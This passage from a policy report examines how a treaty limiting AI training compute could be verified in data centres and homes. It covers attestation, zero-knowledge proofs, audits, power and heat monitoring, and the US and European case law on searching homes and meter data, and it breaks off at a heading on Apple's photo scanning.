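Cankaya argues that an inspector can deter cheating without making it impossible. A state that wants to cheat and stay in the agreement has to avoid discovery every time. It will hold back if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from discovery, is greater than the expected gain. If that loss would be ten times the gain from a secret run, any detection chance above 10% is enough. This reasoning is weaker for a government that expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest between states for good, since it may consider no penalty large enough.

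### Shutdowns, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

The simplest way to show that a data centre is not training anything is to switch it off. Inspectors can confirm this with a visit and a power meter, without learning anything about the data on the disks. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a training pause agreed today would probably take this form, because the tools for checking live workloads are not ready. Inspectors and satellites would watch the idle buildings, which could reopen once better tools were available. A shutdown protects secrets very well but also stops all lawful work. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a monitoring system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

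With attestation, the AI chip itself provides the evidence. When the chip starts, it measures the software being loaded and signs a statement about that software with a secret key the manufacturer built in. Some leading chips already offer this as part of "confidential computing", which also keeps data private while the chip processes it. The inspector can receive only a signed yes or no. Harack and colleagues think governments could quickly extend this approach to an important share of AI compute.

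How far an inspector can trust the signature depends on who is checking whom. An American regulator that trusts Nvidia could use attestation to check an American company. China has less reason to trust an American chip. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) links Chinese scepticism to a dispute in 2025, after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. The chip's owner, who has physical access to it, may also try to extract the key. For these reasons, Cankaya would not rely on attestation for an agreement between rivals. Harack and colleagues also see severe obstacles to adding new functions to AI chips. They say the new functions would take years to reach enough data centres, whereas engineers might design and install separate monitoring devices within months.

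A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trusting anybody's chip. It shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, an operator could prove that it knows secret weights that match a published fingerprint, and that running them on input x gives output y. The operator does extra calculations to produce the proof, and the inspector checks it on an ordinary computer.

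The newest measurements come from FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 and built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports tests on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Proving a reply took about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it, and 94 times at the heaviest load. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. The operator must also prepare the fingerprint of the weights once per model, which takes 39 minutes.

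An overhead of 72 times is more manageable if the inspector checks only a sample of requests. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, or about 9,300 requests of about 1,000 tokens each a day. If the inspector chooses the requests at random and every proof passes, they can be 95% confident that no more than 0.03% of the day's requests went to a different model. Cankaya calculated that similar confidence would require about a hundred chips with zkLLM, an older system tested on a model with 13 billion parameters.

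FlashProve is still far from ready for inspectors to use. It proves the work of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, whereas companies normally serve versions that use rounded fractions. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. A company would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check. Anthropic labels the code an unmaintained research artefact. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements".

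FlashProve also proves inference, not training. A training run of 10²² FLOP takes 16 H100s about a week. If proving training had the same 72-fold overhead, proving the whole run would take the same chips another 17 months, and proving a random 1% of the steps would take about five days. The overhead may well be higher for training, because each step also changes the weights.

Even a proof that takes little compute shows only that certain work took place, not that the chips did nothing else. An operator could supply a proof for every reply to customers while training a secret model on its remaining chips. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the audit room in Cankaya's scheme, but the inspector would still need taps, meters or guards to confirm that the records are complete.

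### Meters, insiders and spies

Baker and colleagues combine six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Three methods that each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation would together miss it only one time in eight, provided their failures are unrelated. The extra methods add little if one bribed guard could disable all three.

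For the sensor layer, inspectors measure the power a site uses and compare it with what the declared work should have used. They also re-run parts of the work to check that the declaration is accurate. Power readings can also help to separate training from inference. Cankaya cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which Anthropic's model Claude classified workloads from records of power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. An operator might try to make one kind of work look like the other. Baker and colleagues also list predicting a workload's power use among the unsolved problems.

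Inspectors could add some versions of the taps and sensors to existing chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that operators could probably get around the chip and device layers until engineers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could be ready sooner. Their effectiveness is hard to predict because it depends on how many employees know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Better lie detectors might help in interviews, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's consent, but third parties will find it hard to verify what they report.

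| Method | What it can show | What else it reveals | Cost or main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown with inspection | The chips are doing no work | Equipment and layout | All lawful work stops |
| Attestation | Which software a chip loaded | Little | Relies on the chip's maker, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps and reruns | What a random sample of the work was | Amount of traffic | Needs guards and an audit room, and nobody has built the full system |
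| Power sensors and reruns | Whether declared work explains the power used | How busy the site is | Expected power is hard to calculate |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Which model produced a reply | Almost nothing | About 72 times the GPU time for each reply proved |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Projects that employees know about | Research plans, employees' private affairs | Depends on loyalty and honesty |
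| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Whatever the agency collects | Hard to prove to others |

### Prototypes and company audits

Several groups are trying to build parts of these systems. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, TIME, 2026) profiles a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. Free Times describes two companies in the field. Lucid Computing is developing software that would run in the protected part of an AI chip and report whether the chip is running a particular model or training one. Amodo Design re-runs parts of a data centre's work to confirm that the data centre is using an approved model. Neither method can find training in a hidden data centre, and both need the operator's cooperation.

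Another approach, which requires less new hardware, is to audit a company's own records, as accountants do. Larsen and Dean propose starting with a database of every job the company runs. For a research job, the database lists the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, the code and the datasets. For a customer's request, it lists the model, the account and normally the full conversation. AI systems and employees then sort the jobs by purpose. About every two weeks, the company publishes the share for each purpose, and an outside auditor verifies the figures.

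In one example from Larsen and Dean, 64% of the compute goes to research and development that improves capabilities and 19% to serving customers. Another 4% goes to safeguards against misuse and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers whose conversations the company also uses for training, so Larsen and Dean count it towards capabilities, for a total of 66%. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work, so that an outsider could judge whether it had sorted them honestly.

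Lifland thinks the audit is essential and publication is desirable but less necessary. A company could therefore show its figures to a regulator without giving them to competitors.

Larsen and Dean estimate that an audit could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to mislead the auditors. The estimate assumes measures beyond their basic method, which they argue is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. It also depends on a workable boundary between capabilities research and other research, which they admit is hard to define precisely. For example, a safety experiment may teach a company how to build a stronger model, in which case they would count it as capabilities work.

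Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. Suppose the figure means six percentage points of a company's total compute. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities research takes 20% of the compute, so the true share might be 26%. That is a large overrun, but the audit would still show that the company had cut back from 66%. The same error is far too big for a ban on large training runs, because in a company with 100,000 H100s, 6% is 6,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two days.

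### Whether more assurance means less secrecy

*Proving the Negative*, an essay in War on the Rocks, argues that increasing assurance may expose valuable information, and that limiting this exposure leaves some doubt. Its example is the early 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban required inspections, but each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The United States asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

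Automatic reruns greatly reduce this conflict. Increasing the number of checks from 300 to 3,000 raises the chance of catching a 0.1% violation from 26% to 95%. As long as the operator complies, the inspector still receives only a list of pieces that passed. If each check returns a yes or a no, 3,000 checks reveal at most 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so nobody could steal a model through the answers.

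A small leak could still let a thief steal something else, such as an encryption key, which is often only 32 bytes long. Cankaya warns that even a few bits escaping from the audit room could matter. An inspector who could ask anything might also learn a trade secret from a single yes, by asking whether a model uses a particular training method. To protect the operator, both sides must agree on the questions in advance and check the software that answers them.

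For users, the main issue is how much the rule covers. The audit room has to process some conversations to confirm that a chip was doing inference with an approved model, but it does not need to judge what they are about. Cankaya's system could also use an AI model to screen them for forbidden uses, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. No person would read the messages, but software would search them under an agreement with a foreign government. The inspectors could also apply new tests to old records. Verifying a limit on training requires neither the screening nor the new tests, so negotiators could leave both out.

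Users lose some privacy even if no inspector ever selects their conversations, because the operator has to keep the conversations, or enough data to reproduce them, for as long as the inspector may ask for them. This conflicts with the promise some services make to delete customers' conversations immediately. Larsen and Dean leave those customers' conversations out of their database, which protects the customers but gives the auditor less evidence about what the chips were doing.

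The argument in War on the Rocks remains strong for evidence from outside the audit room. To know that the records are complete, an inspector must know how many chips a site has and how busy they are, facts an army may want to hide. After an alarm, investigators may have to look at data the system normally conceals, perhaps under managed-access rules like those for chemical plants. The essay also warns that better AI analysis lets inspectors infer more from information they already have. For example, an analyst with several years of power readings might work out when a company trains its main models.

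Hidden sites are the hardest problem, because the audit room doesn't help find them. A government that wants more assurance about them has to collect more intelligence or demand more visits, as in 1963. The conflict between assurance and secrecy is therefore fairly mild at a declared data centre but much sharper everywhere else.

### Why these schemes do not scale to homes

All the schemes that check live workloads with high confidence assume a guarded building. In Cankaya's design, cameras, sensors or guards monitor who enters and which devices they touch, and tamper-evident seals are only an additional protection. In a home, equivalent security would require putting a camera beside the computer and giving strangers the right to inspect its cables.

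Monitoring home computers this way would also cost far too much. If monitoring may cost at most 1% of the hardware's price, the budget is $10 million for a data centre with a billion dollars' worth of chips, but only $20 for a $2,000 gaming computer. That would not pay for an inspector's trip to the house, let alone an audit room, which Cankaya expects to fill about three server racks.

Even if the equipment were free, homes would lack the necessary records. A company's engineers log its jobs and can explain its traffic, but nobody keeps a list of the messages, photographs, films and games that pass through a family's connection. To apply the scheme at home, a device would have to hash all of this traffic, and somebody would have to store it in case an inspector asked for a piece. In a data centre, the inspector deals with the operator rather than the users, but at home they are the same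 person, so inspecting the operator's records would also expose the user's private life.

Sampling also works poorly across separate households. To be 95% confident of catching a computer that spends 1% of its work on forbidden training, inspectors need about 300 checks of that computer, or 30 billion checks across 100 million homes. If they instead visited 6,000 homes at random, and 50,000 of the 100 million belonged to a forbidden training project, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one participant. On average they would find three and disturb 5,997 innocent households. Each discovery would incriminate one volunteer out of 50,000, whereas a discovery in a data centre incriminates the operator of the whole site. The volunteer might still lead the police to the organisers.

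Attestation would be the easiest method to extend to home computers, since it needs no guard and little extra equipment. But many home computers have no graphics card that can attest to its work, and the owner has unlimited time to tamper with the machine in private. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer graphics processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so some agreements might have to regulate them or restrict their AI functions in the hardware. Governments could also exempt weaker hardware. Harack and colleagues expect this to leave a significant share of AI work unregulated, at least at first, but to make an agreement much easier to carry out.

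## Detecting heavy computing in a home from outside

Homes won't have audit rooms, but an outsider can learn something about a house without going in. A computer training an AI model turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, and it may exchange data with other computers. American police have used electricity records and heat cameras to look for cannabis growing indoors, because the lamps use a lot of power. Their experience shows how such methods work in practice and what can happen to innocent people who use a lot of electricity.

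### Electricity

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that a server with eight H100s drew at most 8.4 kilowatts (kW) while training image and language models, below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW. Two such servers hold 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow without a declaration. Together they would draw about 17 kW, or roughly 20 kW with air conditioning.

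The average American household bought 10,791 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity in 2022, equivalent to a constant 1.2 kW, according to the US Energy Information Administration's page *How much electricity does an American home use?* The two servers would use that year's total in just over three weeks. The table's figures for the gaming computer, the car and the heating are examples, not averages.

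| Load | Power while running | Use in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Electric car, charging two hours a day | 7 kW | 420 kWh |
| Gaming computer, day and night | 0.6 kW | 430 kWh |
| Average American home, everything included | 1.2 kW on average | 890 kWh |
| One H100, with its share of the server and cooling | 1.25 kW | 900 kWh |
| Electric heating, on half the time in a cold month | 10 kW | 3,600 kWh |
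| Two eight-chip H100 servers with cooling | 20 kW | 14,400 kWh |

A cluster of 16 H100s would stand out on a monthly bill. A car charger draws 7–11 kW but stops after some hours, whereas a training run continues day and night, including in summer. A single gaming computer would not stand out, because running one constantly at 450 watts would raise an average home's monthly use to about 1,220 kWh, the amount the average home in Louisiana already buys.

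Even a load as large as the cluster's could come from grow lights for cannabis, a heated swimming pool or a workshop. Cryptocurrency mining is especially hard to tell apart from training, because miners can run the same graphics cards day and night.

Power measurements taken at the server are more informative than readings from a household meter. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) reports that two types of AI model, transformers and the convolutional networks often used for images, produce distinct patterns of power use. A household meter measures the combined power use of the server, the refrigerator and everything else in the home, and often records only one figure every 15 minutes or every hour.

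Electricity use also does not show how much training took place. Latif and colleagues cut the energy needed to train an image model by a factor of four just by having the server process more images at a time.

Electricity meter readings are better for ruling out a large training run in a home than for proving that one took place. At the measured 8.4 kW and 50% utilisation, an H100 server performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per kWh. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, where MIRI's ban begins, would therefore take about 290,000 kWh, or 27 years of an average home's electricity. A household that used 10,791 kWh in a year could not have performed more than 4% of such a run on H100s, even if all that electricity had gone to computing. It could still have contributed a small share to a pooled run. The maximum also rises as chips become more efficient, and it is too low for homes with solar panels, which may use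 more electricity than they buy, according to the EIA.

A house with 16 H100s, the starting threshold, uses as much electricity as 17 average homes. As states lowered the threshold to match gains in efficiency, a house at the limit would stand out less. If efficiency tripled each year, the threshold would fall to 1.8 H100s after two years. A house with that many would use as much electricity as three average homes, which a large house with electric heating can do in winter without any AI chips.

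### What finer readings reveal about daily life

Inspectors need readings more often than once a month to pick out a smaller load. Smart meters can provide them, because they record electricity use at short intervals and usually send the readings to the utility automatically. A computer in constant use would raise the lowest reading of the night for weeks, but so would an aquarium, a dehumidifier or a patient's oxygen machine. The same readings would also show a good deal about how the household lives.

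A kettle that draws 3 kW for three minutes uses 0.15 kWh. A meter that records every second shows this as a sharp block. Averaged over 15 minutes, the kettle adds only 0.6 kW, which could come from another appliance, and in a monthly total it disappears. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, described how researchers compare such patterns with a library of appliances' "load signatures" to predict which appliances a home has and when people use them. The accuracy depends on how often the meter records. Ulrich Greveler and colleagues in Germany showed in 2012 that readings every two seconds could identify the film playing on a television, because bright and dark scenes draw different amounts of power.

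Naperville's meters recorded electricity use every 15 minutes, and the city kept the data for up to three years. Residents could not opt out. A group of them sued, alleging that the readings revealed when people were at home, when they slept and ate, and when they charged their cars, which gave clues to their travel. The court assumed these claims were true, without testing them at trial, and considered whether the city had violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches.

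The Seventh Circuit held that collecting the readings was a search but a reasonable one. Utility staff collected them with no intention of prosecuting anyone, nobody entered the home, and the city promised not to give them to the police without a warrant or court order. The readings also helped the utility restore power after failures and offer cheaper electricity when demand was low. The court remarked that "using too much electricity is not yet a crime in Naperville". It warned that its conclusion could change if a city took readings at shorter intervals or gave the police easier access.

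A government that used meters to enforce a compute limit would lose most of these justifications, because it would be collecting the data to catch violators, and heavy electricity use would be evidence against the customer. The case is therefore a poor precedent for such a scheme, even though the city won.

The ruling might also protect residents less as smart meters spread. Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, notes that collecting smart-meter data counts as a search only until the meters come into "general public use". Most American homes now have one, but a court could still decide that the meters are not in general public use, because utilities operate them and the public does not use them to look into other people's homes.

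Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, meter readings that someone can link to a household are personal data. A utility needs a legal basis for each use, must collect no more than the purpose requires, and cannot freely reuse billing data for something else. In 2009, the Dutch Senate refused to make smart meters compulsory after legal scholars argued that this would violate the right to respect for private life. The European Data Protection Supervisor warned in 2012 that the meters could track what people do in their homes.

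None of this forbids a European state from searching meter data for AI training. States may interfere with private life to prevent crime or protect national security if the interference has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. A government would have to explain why it needed readings from every home to find a few clusters. A monthly check for loads of 20 kW would be much easier to defend than a check for a single computer, because the latter would need readings detailed enough to show when a family goes to bed.

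### Heat

Two H100 servers would produce 17 kilowatts of heat year-round, about the full output of a central-heating furnace in a medium-sized house. A gaming computer gives off about as much heat as five people sitting in the room. A heat camera pointed at the house from the street might detect the servers but would have little chance of detecting the gaming computer.

The leading case on heat cameras is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis at his home in Oregon. In January 1992, they scanned the building from a car with a thermal imager. The roof over the garage and one side wall were hotter than the rest of the home, and the home was much warmer than neighbouring homes. An agent concluded that Kyllo was using high-intensity lamps. A judge issued a warrant based on the images, Kyllo's utility bills and tips from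 informants, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

The agents were right about Kyllo, but the court held, by five votes to four, that the scan was a search and presumptively unreasonable without a warrant. The rule applies when the government uses a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could otherwise have learned only by going in. The government argued that the camera had picked up only heat from the outside of the walls and revealed nothing intimate. Justice Scalia replied for the majority that "all details are intimate details" in a home, and that even this crude device might disclose at what hour "the lady of the house" takes her nightly bath.

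Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought that heat leaving a building enters the public domain, like the smell of cooking, and that a neighbour might learn as much by watching snow melt on the roof. He also called the exception for devices in general public use perverse, because it removes protection as intrusive equipment becomes more common. In 2001 anyone could already rent a thermal imager by calling a freephone number, and small ones that attach to a phone are now cheap.

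Under *Kyllo*, inspectors could not lawfully drive along American streets scanning every house for heat from hidden servers. They could seek a warrant to scan one suspected house, but a scan would add little to a meter reading because both measure the same energy. The scan could show which room is hot, or reveal heavy electricity use in a home whose meter reading seems too low, but it could not distinguish a computer's heat from a lamp's.

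### Network traffic

A cluster that fits in one house can train a model with little internet traffic. The best model that can be trained with 10²² FLOP needs about 180 billion tokens, or roughly 700 gigabytes of text, which is about as much data as a hundred hours of 4K film. The owner needs to download the text only once, and all of the training can happen in the house.

Pooled training produces more traffic. A typical home connection would need nine minutes to upload a 4-gigabyte model with 2 billion parameters. An internet provider could notice a home that uploads the same large amount at regular intervals for weeks. Compressing these exchanges makes home training practical but also harder to detect. If a training method compresses them a hundredfold, each upload takes about five seconds and looks much like a phone backing up its photographs.

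Encryption usually hides what a home sends, but the internet provider still sees when traffic passes, how much there is, and the address at the other end. The address is the most useful of these. If investigators know which servers coordinate a forbidden project, they can ask the provider which customers connect to them regularly. That list might include people who only read the project's website, so investigators would also have to look at how much data each customer exchanged.

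Keeping such records about everyone would be very intrusive, since the addresses a household contacts can reveal its members' illnesses, politics and religion. American law on records held by companies is unsettled. The Supreme Court decided in 1979 that collecting the numbers somebody dials is not a search, because the caller has shared them with the telephone company. In 2018 it refused to extend this reasoning to a phone's location history. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected laws that made providers keep everyone's traffic records to fight crime, but it allows this for a limited period when a state faces a serious threat to national security. A government that feared a secret superintelligence project would probably rely on that exception.

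### False alarms across a whole country

Suppose 100 of 130 million American households hide a forbidden cluster, and a remote check catches nine in ten of them but wrongly flags one innocent household in a thousand. The check would flag 90 violators and about 130,000 innocent households. If the police visited every flagged address, they would find a violator at about one in 1,400. For at least half of the flags to be right, the check could wrongly flag no more than one innocent household in 1.4 million.

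Whether the one-in-a-thousand rate is realistic depends on the load that triggers a flag. Very few homes use 14,000 kWh a month, so a search for 16 H100s might do better. A search for one or two H100s would do much worse, because the electricity used for heating and air conditioning varies between homes by more than one or two H100s use.

A second check would help if its mistakes had different causes from those of the first. With the same error rates, it would reduce the list to 81 violators and about 130 innocent households. A heat camera is not independent of a meter, since a family that heats a greenhouse will fail both checks. Network records would be more independent, but a cluster in a single house produces little traffic to record.

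### Sacramento's search for cannabis growers

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a utility in California, ran searches of this kind for about a decade. Police asked it to search its customers' records for heavy electricity use because they wanted to find homes growing more cannabis than the law allowed. Much of the public information about the programme comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented the plaintiffs in a lawsuit challenging the programme.

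According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, police asked the Sacramento Municipal Utility District several times a year to search the records of all 650,000 customers. Analysts looked for high monthly use and then examined hourly readings for suspicious patterns. The utility sent police more than 33,000 tips over ten years, or about one a year for every 200 customers. At the same rate, a programme covering 130 million households would produce about 660,000 tips a year. Some of the Sacramento tips presumably led to real cannabis growers, but the total does not show how many.

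The threshold for suspicion fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014, nearly eight times the national average, to 2,800 kWh in 2023, about three times the average. EFF reports that SMUD's analysts admitted that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain such use, and that one analyst said they had used 3,500 kWh themselves the previous month. A home with two H100s would stay just below the 2023 threshold.

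One of the plaintiffs, Alfonso Nguyen, is an immigrant from Vietnam who uses more electricity than average because of a spinal injury. In a statement on EFF's page *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, he describes two warrantless visits by sheriff's deputies. On the first, a deputy pushed his wheelchair aside and searched the house. On the second, deputies told him that SMUD had reported his electricity use, accused him of growing cannabis and threatened to arrest him. He says he has never grown it. A person in his position has to tell the police about a medical condition to clear himself of such a suspicion.

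EFF quotes notes in which analysts called one home suspicious because it was "4k [kWh], Asian". According to EFF, the city fined property owners nearly $100 million in two years, with more than 85% of that imposed on owners of Asian descent. A high reading has many innocent explanations, and officials may rely on prejudice when choosing which flagged homes to pursue.

The residents sued in 2022 and won part of their case. In the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), signed on 8 January, the judge found that SMUD had broken a state law on the confidentiality of customers' electricity data. The utility had released names, addresses and readings for whole postal districts in response to regular police requests. SMUD had drafted the request form, which had the words "ongoing investigation" already printed on it. The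 judge ordered SMUD to stop releasing data by postal district unless an ongoing investigation really exists.

The Sacramento County Superior Court rejected the residents' claim that the programme was an unreasonable search under the California constitution. It also rejected all their claims against the city and its police chief. The residents therefore won only under a statute, which legislators could amend to allow searches for AI training. EFF argues that utilities throughout California should now refuse such requests, but a trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

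It also took years to establish what had happened. EFF's lawyers asked for about $2.1 million in their *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026). They had gone through nearly 100,000 pages of documents, some of them obtained from other local governments because SMUD had not kept much of its correspondence with the police. Few innocent households could pay for such a case themselves.

### Ways to expose fewer homes

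A law could limit the search to very large loads, for example by telling utilities to flag only homes that average more than 10 kW over 30 days. An average home would reach that level if it also ran seven H100s constantly. Utilities could check this with the monthly totals they already use for billing, so the check would not reveal when residents sleep. Sacramento's threshold fell by 60% in nine years, which is a reason to write the number into the law.

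The treaty's threshold keeps falling. At the threefold rate, it would reach seven H100s in about nine months, and after that a check with a fixed number would begin to miss clusters that the treaty covers. Legislators would then have to either accept missing them or lower the number, which would flag more innocent homes.

The meter could also do the calculation itself. It would send twelve results a year, each showing only whether the month's average was above 10 kW, instead of 35,040 quarter-hour readings. This would protect privacy most where the utility does not already collect detailed readings. Residents would have to trust that nobody changes the calculation, since many utilities can update their meters' software remotely. Independent experts could inspect the software, and the law could require public notice before any change.

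A meter that reports only whether a home's power use is high still discloses lawful behaviour, because it flags heated pools as well as forbidden training. In his *Kyllo* dissent, Justice Stevens recalled an earlier decision that a dog's sniff is not a search if it discloses only whether drugs are present. Unlike the meter, a device that detected only forbidden training might have a claim to the same treatment.

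For that reason, a utility could withhold flagged customers' names until a judge approved their release. The police would first learn only that a district contained, say, three homes above the limit. To get a name, they would need other evidence about that home, because a flag that is wrong 1,400 times for each time it is right is far too weak for a criminal search warrant. Naperville's promise to require a warrant or court order is a simpler version of this rule. The rule would fail if judges approved every request, but the police would still have to leave a written record of each one.

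Remote signals are much more useful if investigators already have a lead. Suppose sales records list 10,000 households that bought unusual amounts of AI hardware, including 50 of the 100 violators. The check that flagged 130,000 innocent homes across the country would now flag 45 violators and about ten innocent households. Many judges would probably consider that enough for a warrant. Using sales records also intrudes on privacy, but far fewer people buy such hardware than use electricity. Investigators would need an informant or some other lead to find the 50 violators who aren't in the records.

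## Searching or scanning a home computer

Electricity bills and internet records can raise suspicion about a house, but confirming that someone there trained an AI model requires examining the computer. Police can search one machine with a warrant, inspectors could visit homes in turn as housing inspectors do, or a government could require monitoring software on every computer. Each option affects many more innocent people than the one before, and courts would be less likely to allow it.

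### Searching one machine with a warrant

A forensic search starts with an application to a judge. In the United States, police need probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what they may look for. They then seize the computer or copy its disks, and federal rules let them take the data away and sort through it later. Examiners work on a copy to avoid altering the original, and record a hash of the data so that a court can check that nobody has changed it.

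In an AI case, examiners would look for model weights, training code, datasets and logs. They could estimate the computation used in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by 6. A 4-gigabyte file of 16-bit weights holds about 2 billion parameters. If the log records a trillion tokens of training text, the run took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, just above the level at which MIRI's draft treaty requires approval. Without the log, the examiners would know the size of the model but not how much training it had received, or whether the owner had downloaded it. If the disk is encrypted, the examiners may find nothing readable. American courts disagree about whether a judge can order a suspect to reveal a password, because the Constitution protects people from being forced to testify against themselves.

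The search may also expose everything else the family keeps on the disk. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, although they may search the person's pockets without one. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that searching a phone would typically reveal more to the government than the most thorough search of a house. A judge can limit this exposure by narrowing the warrant, for example to files larger than a gigabyte. The weights of a 2-billion-parameter model are far bigger than a letter or a photograph, so examiners could leave most private documents unopened, but they could not skip long home videos.

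European law also requires a search to be no broader than the suspicion behind it justifies. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, protects private life, the home and correspondence. In *Robathin v. Austria* (2012), police investigating a lawyer for offences against two named people copied all of his office's electronic files. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that there were grounds for a search but found a violation of Article 8, because the Austrian judges had not adequately explained why police needed all the data rather than just the data about those two people.

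Investigators might try to avoid searching the home by asking companies for the data they hold. Since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018, police have generally needed a warrant to get a phone's location history from the network operator. The Court extended this protection in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. After a robbery at a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres of the building around that time. Google first supplied the data without names. After the police had narrowed the list twice, Google identified three people, including Okello Chatrie.

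The court held, by six votes to three, that the police had conducted a search. The government had argued that the location data covered too short a period to count as a search, and that Chatrie had shared it with Google voluntarily. CyberScoop quotes Justice Kagan's view that new technology should not change "what individuals had reasonably thought they could withhold from the Government". She compared location records with the emails, documents and photographs that people keep on a company's servers but reasonably regard as their own. Police would therefore probably also need a warrant for a home computer's online backup.

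Legal protection for other records is less certain. Fallon, a litigation lawyer, contrasts *Chatrie* with an earlier case, *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches. *Chatrie* also left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, though two justices thought its later stages were too vague. The lower court's decision could affect AI investigations, because police might seek a similar warrant for the names of everyone who connected to a forbidden project's server.

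### Routine inspection of homes

In 1963, a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit asked to see the ground-floor rooms where Roland Camara was living, apparently in breach of the building's permit. Camara refused three times because the inspectors had no warrant, and the police arrested him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the city could not prosecute him for refusing. But it held that inspectors can get a warrant based on conditions in the whole area, such as the age of its buildings, without suspecting a particular home.

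The court gave three reasons for this relaxed standard. The public and the courts had long accepted housing inspections. Inspectors had no other good way to find hazards such as faulty wiring, which nobody can see from the street. The inspections were also neither personal nor aimed at finding evidence of crime, so they invaded privacy less than a police search.

Unlike a check of the wiring, a search of a computer is personal, and if exceeding the limit is a crime, the inspectors are looking for evidence of one. A government could still argue that AI training resembles faulty wiring, since it is hard to see from outside and may endanger the neighbours. But the court also said that the public interest in recovering stolen or contraband goods "would hardly justify a sweeping search of an entire city", and a search of every home for forbidden models looks much more like that than like a check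 of the wiring.

An inspection limited to hardware would have a better chance in court. An eight-chip H100 server weighs well over 100 kilograms and is very loud, so an inspector could rule out a cluster of 16 H100s in a few minutes without touching the family's computer. But if the threshold fell to one gaming card, the inspector could not tell how the owner had used the card by looking at it, and would have to search the computer.

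Routine visits would also take a large workforce. An inspector who visited five homes a day, 220 days a year, would cover 1,100 homes, so a government would need about 91,000 inspectors to visit 100 million homes once a year. An owner could still train a model between visits.

Inspectors can enter some businesses without a warrant. *New York v. Burger* (1987) allowed this for car junkyards, which are a major market for stolen parts, and set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary for that regulation, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion well enough to replace a warrant.

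The exception is narrow, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015) lists only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Los Angeles had required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and owners who refused risked six months in jail. The court struck down the requirement because owners could not ask a neutral official to review the demand before facing a penalty. Justice Sotomayor wrote that hotels are not intrinsically dangerous, though criminals can misuse them, as they can practically any business premises.

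A large AI data centre might one day qualify as a fifth closely regulated industry if judges thought it as dangerous as a mine, though it has no comparable history of regulation. Home computers are more like hotels, because they have many ordinary uses. Licensing their owners probably would not change this, since every business in Los Angeles needs a licence and that did not help the city's case. A right to review could also leave a household without its computer, because police who reasonably suspected that the owner would delete files could probably hold the machine until the hearing.

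### Apple's plan to scan photographs

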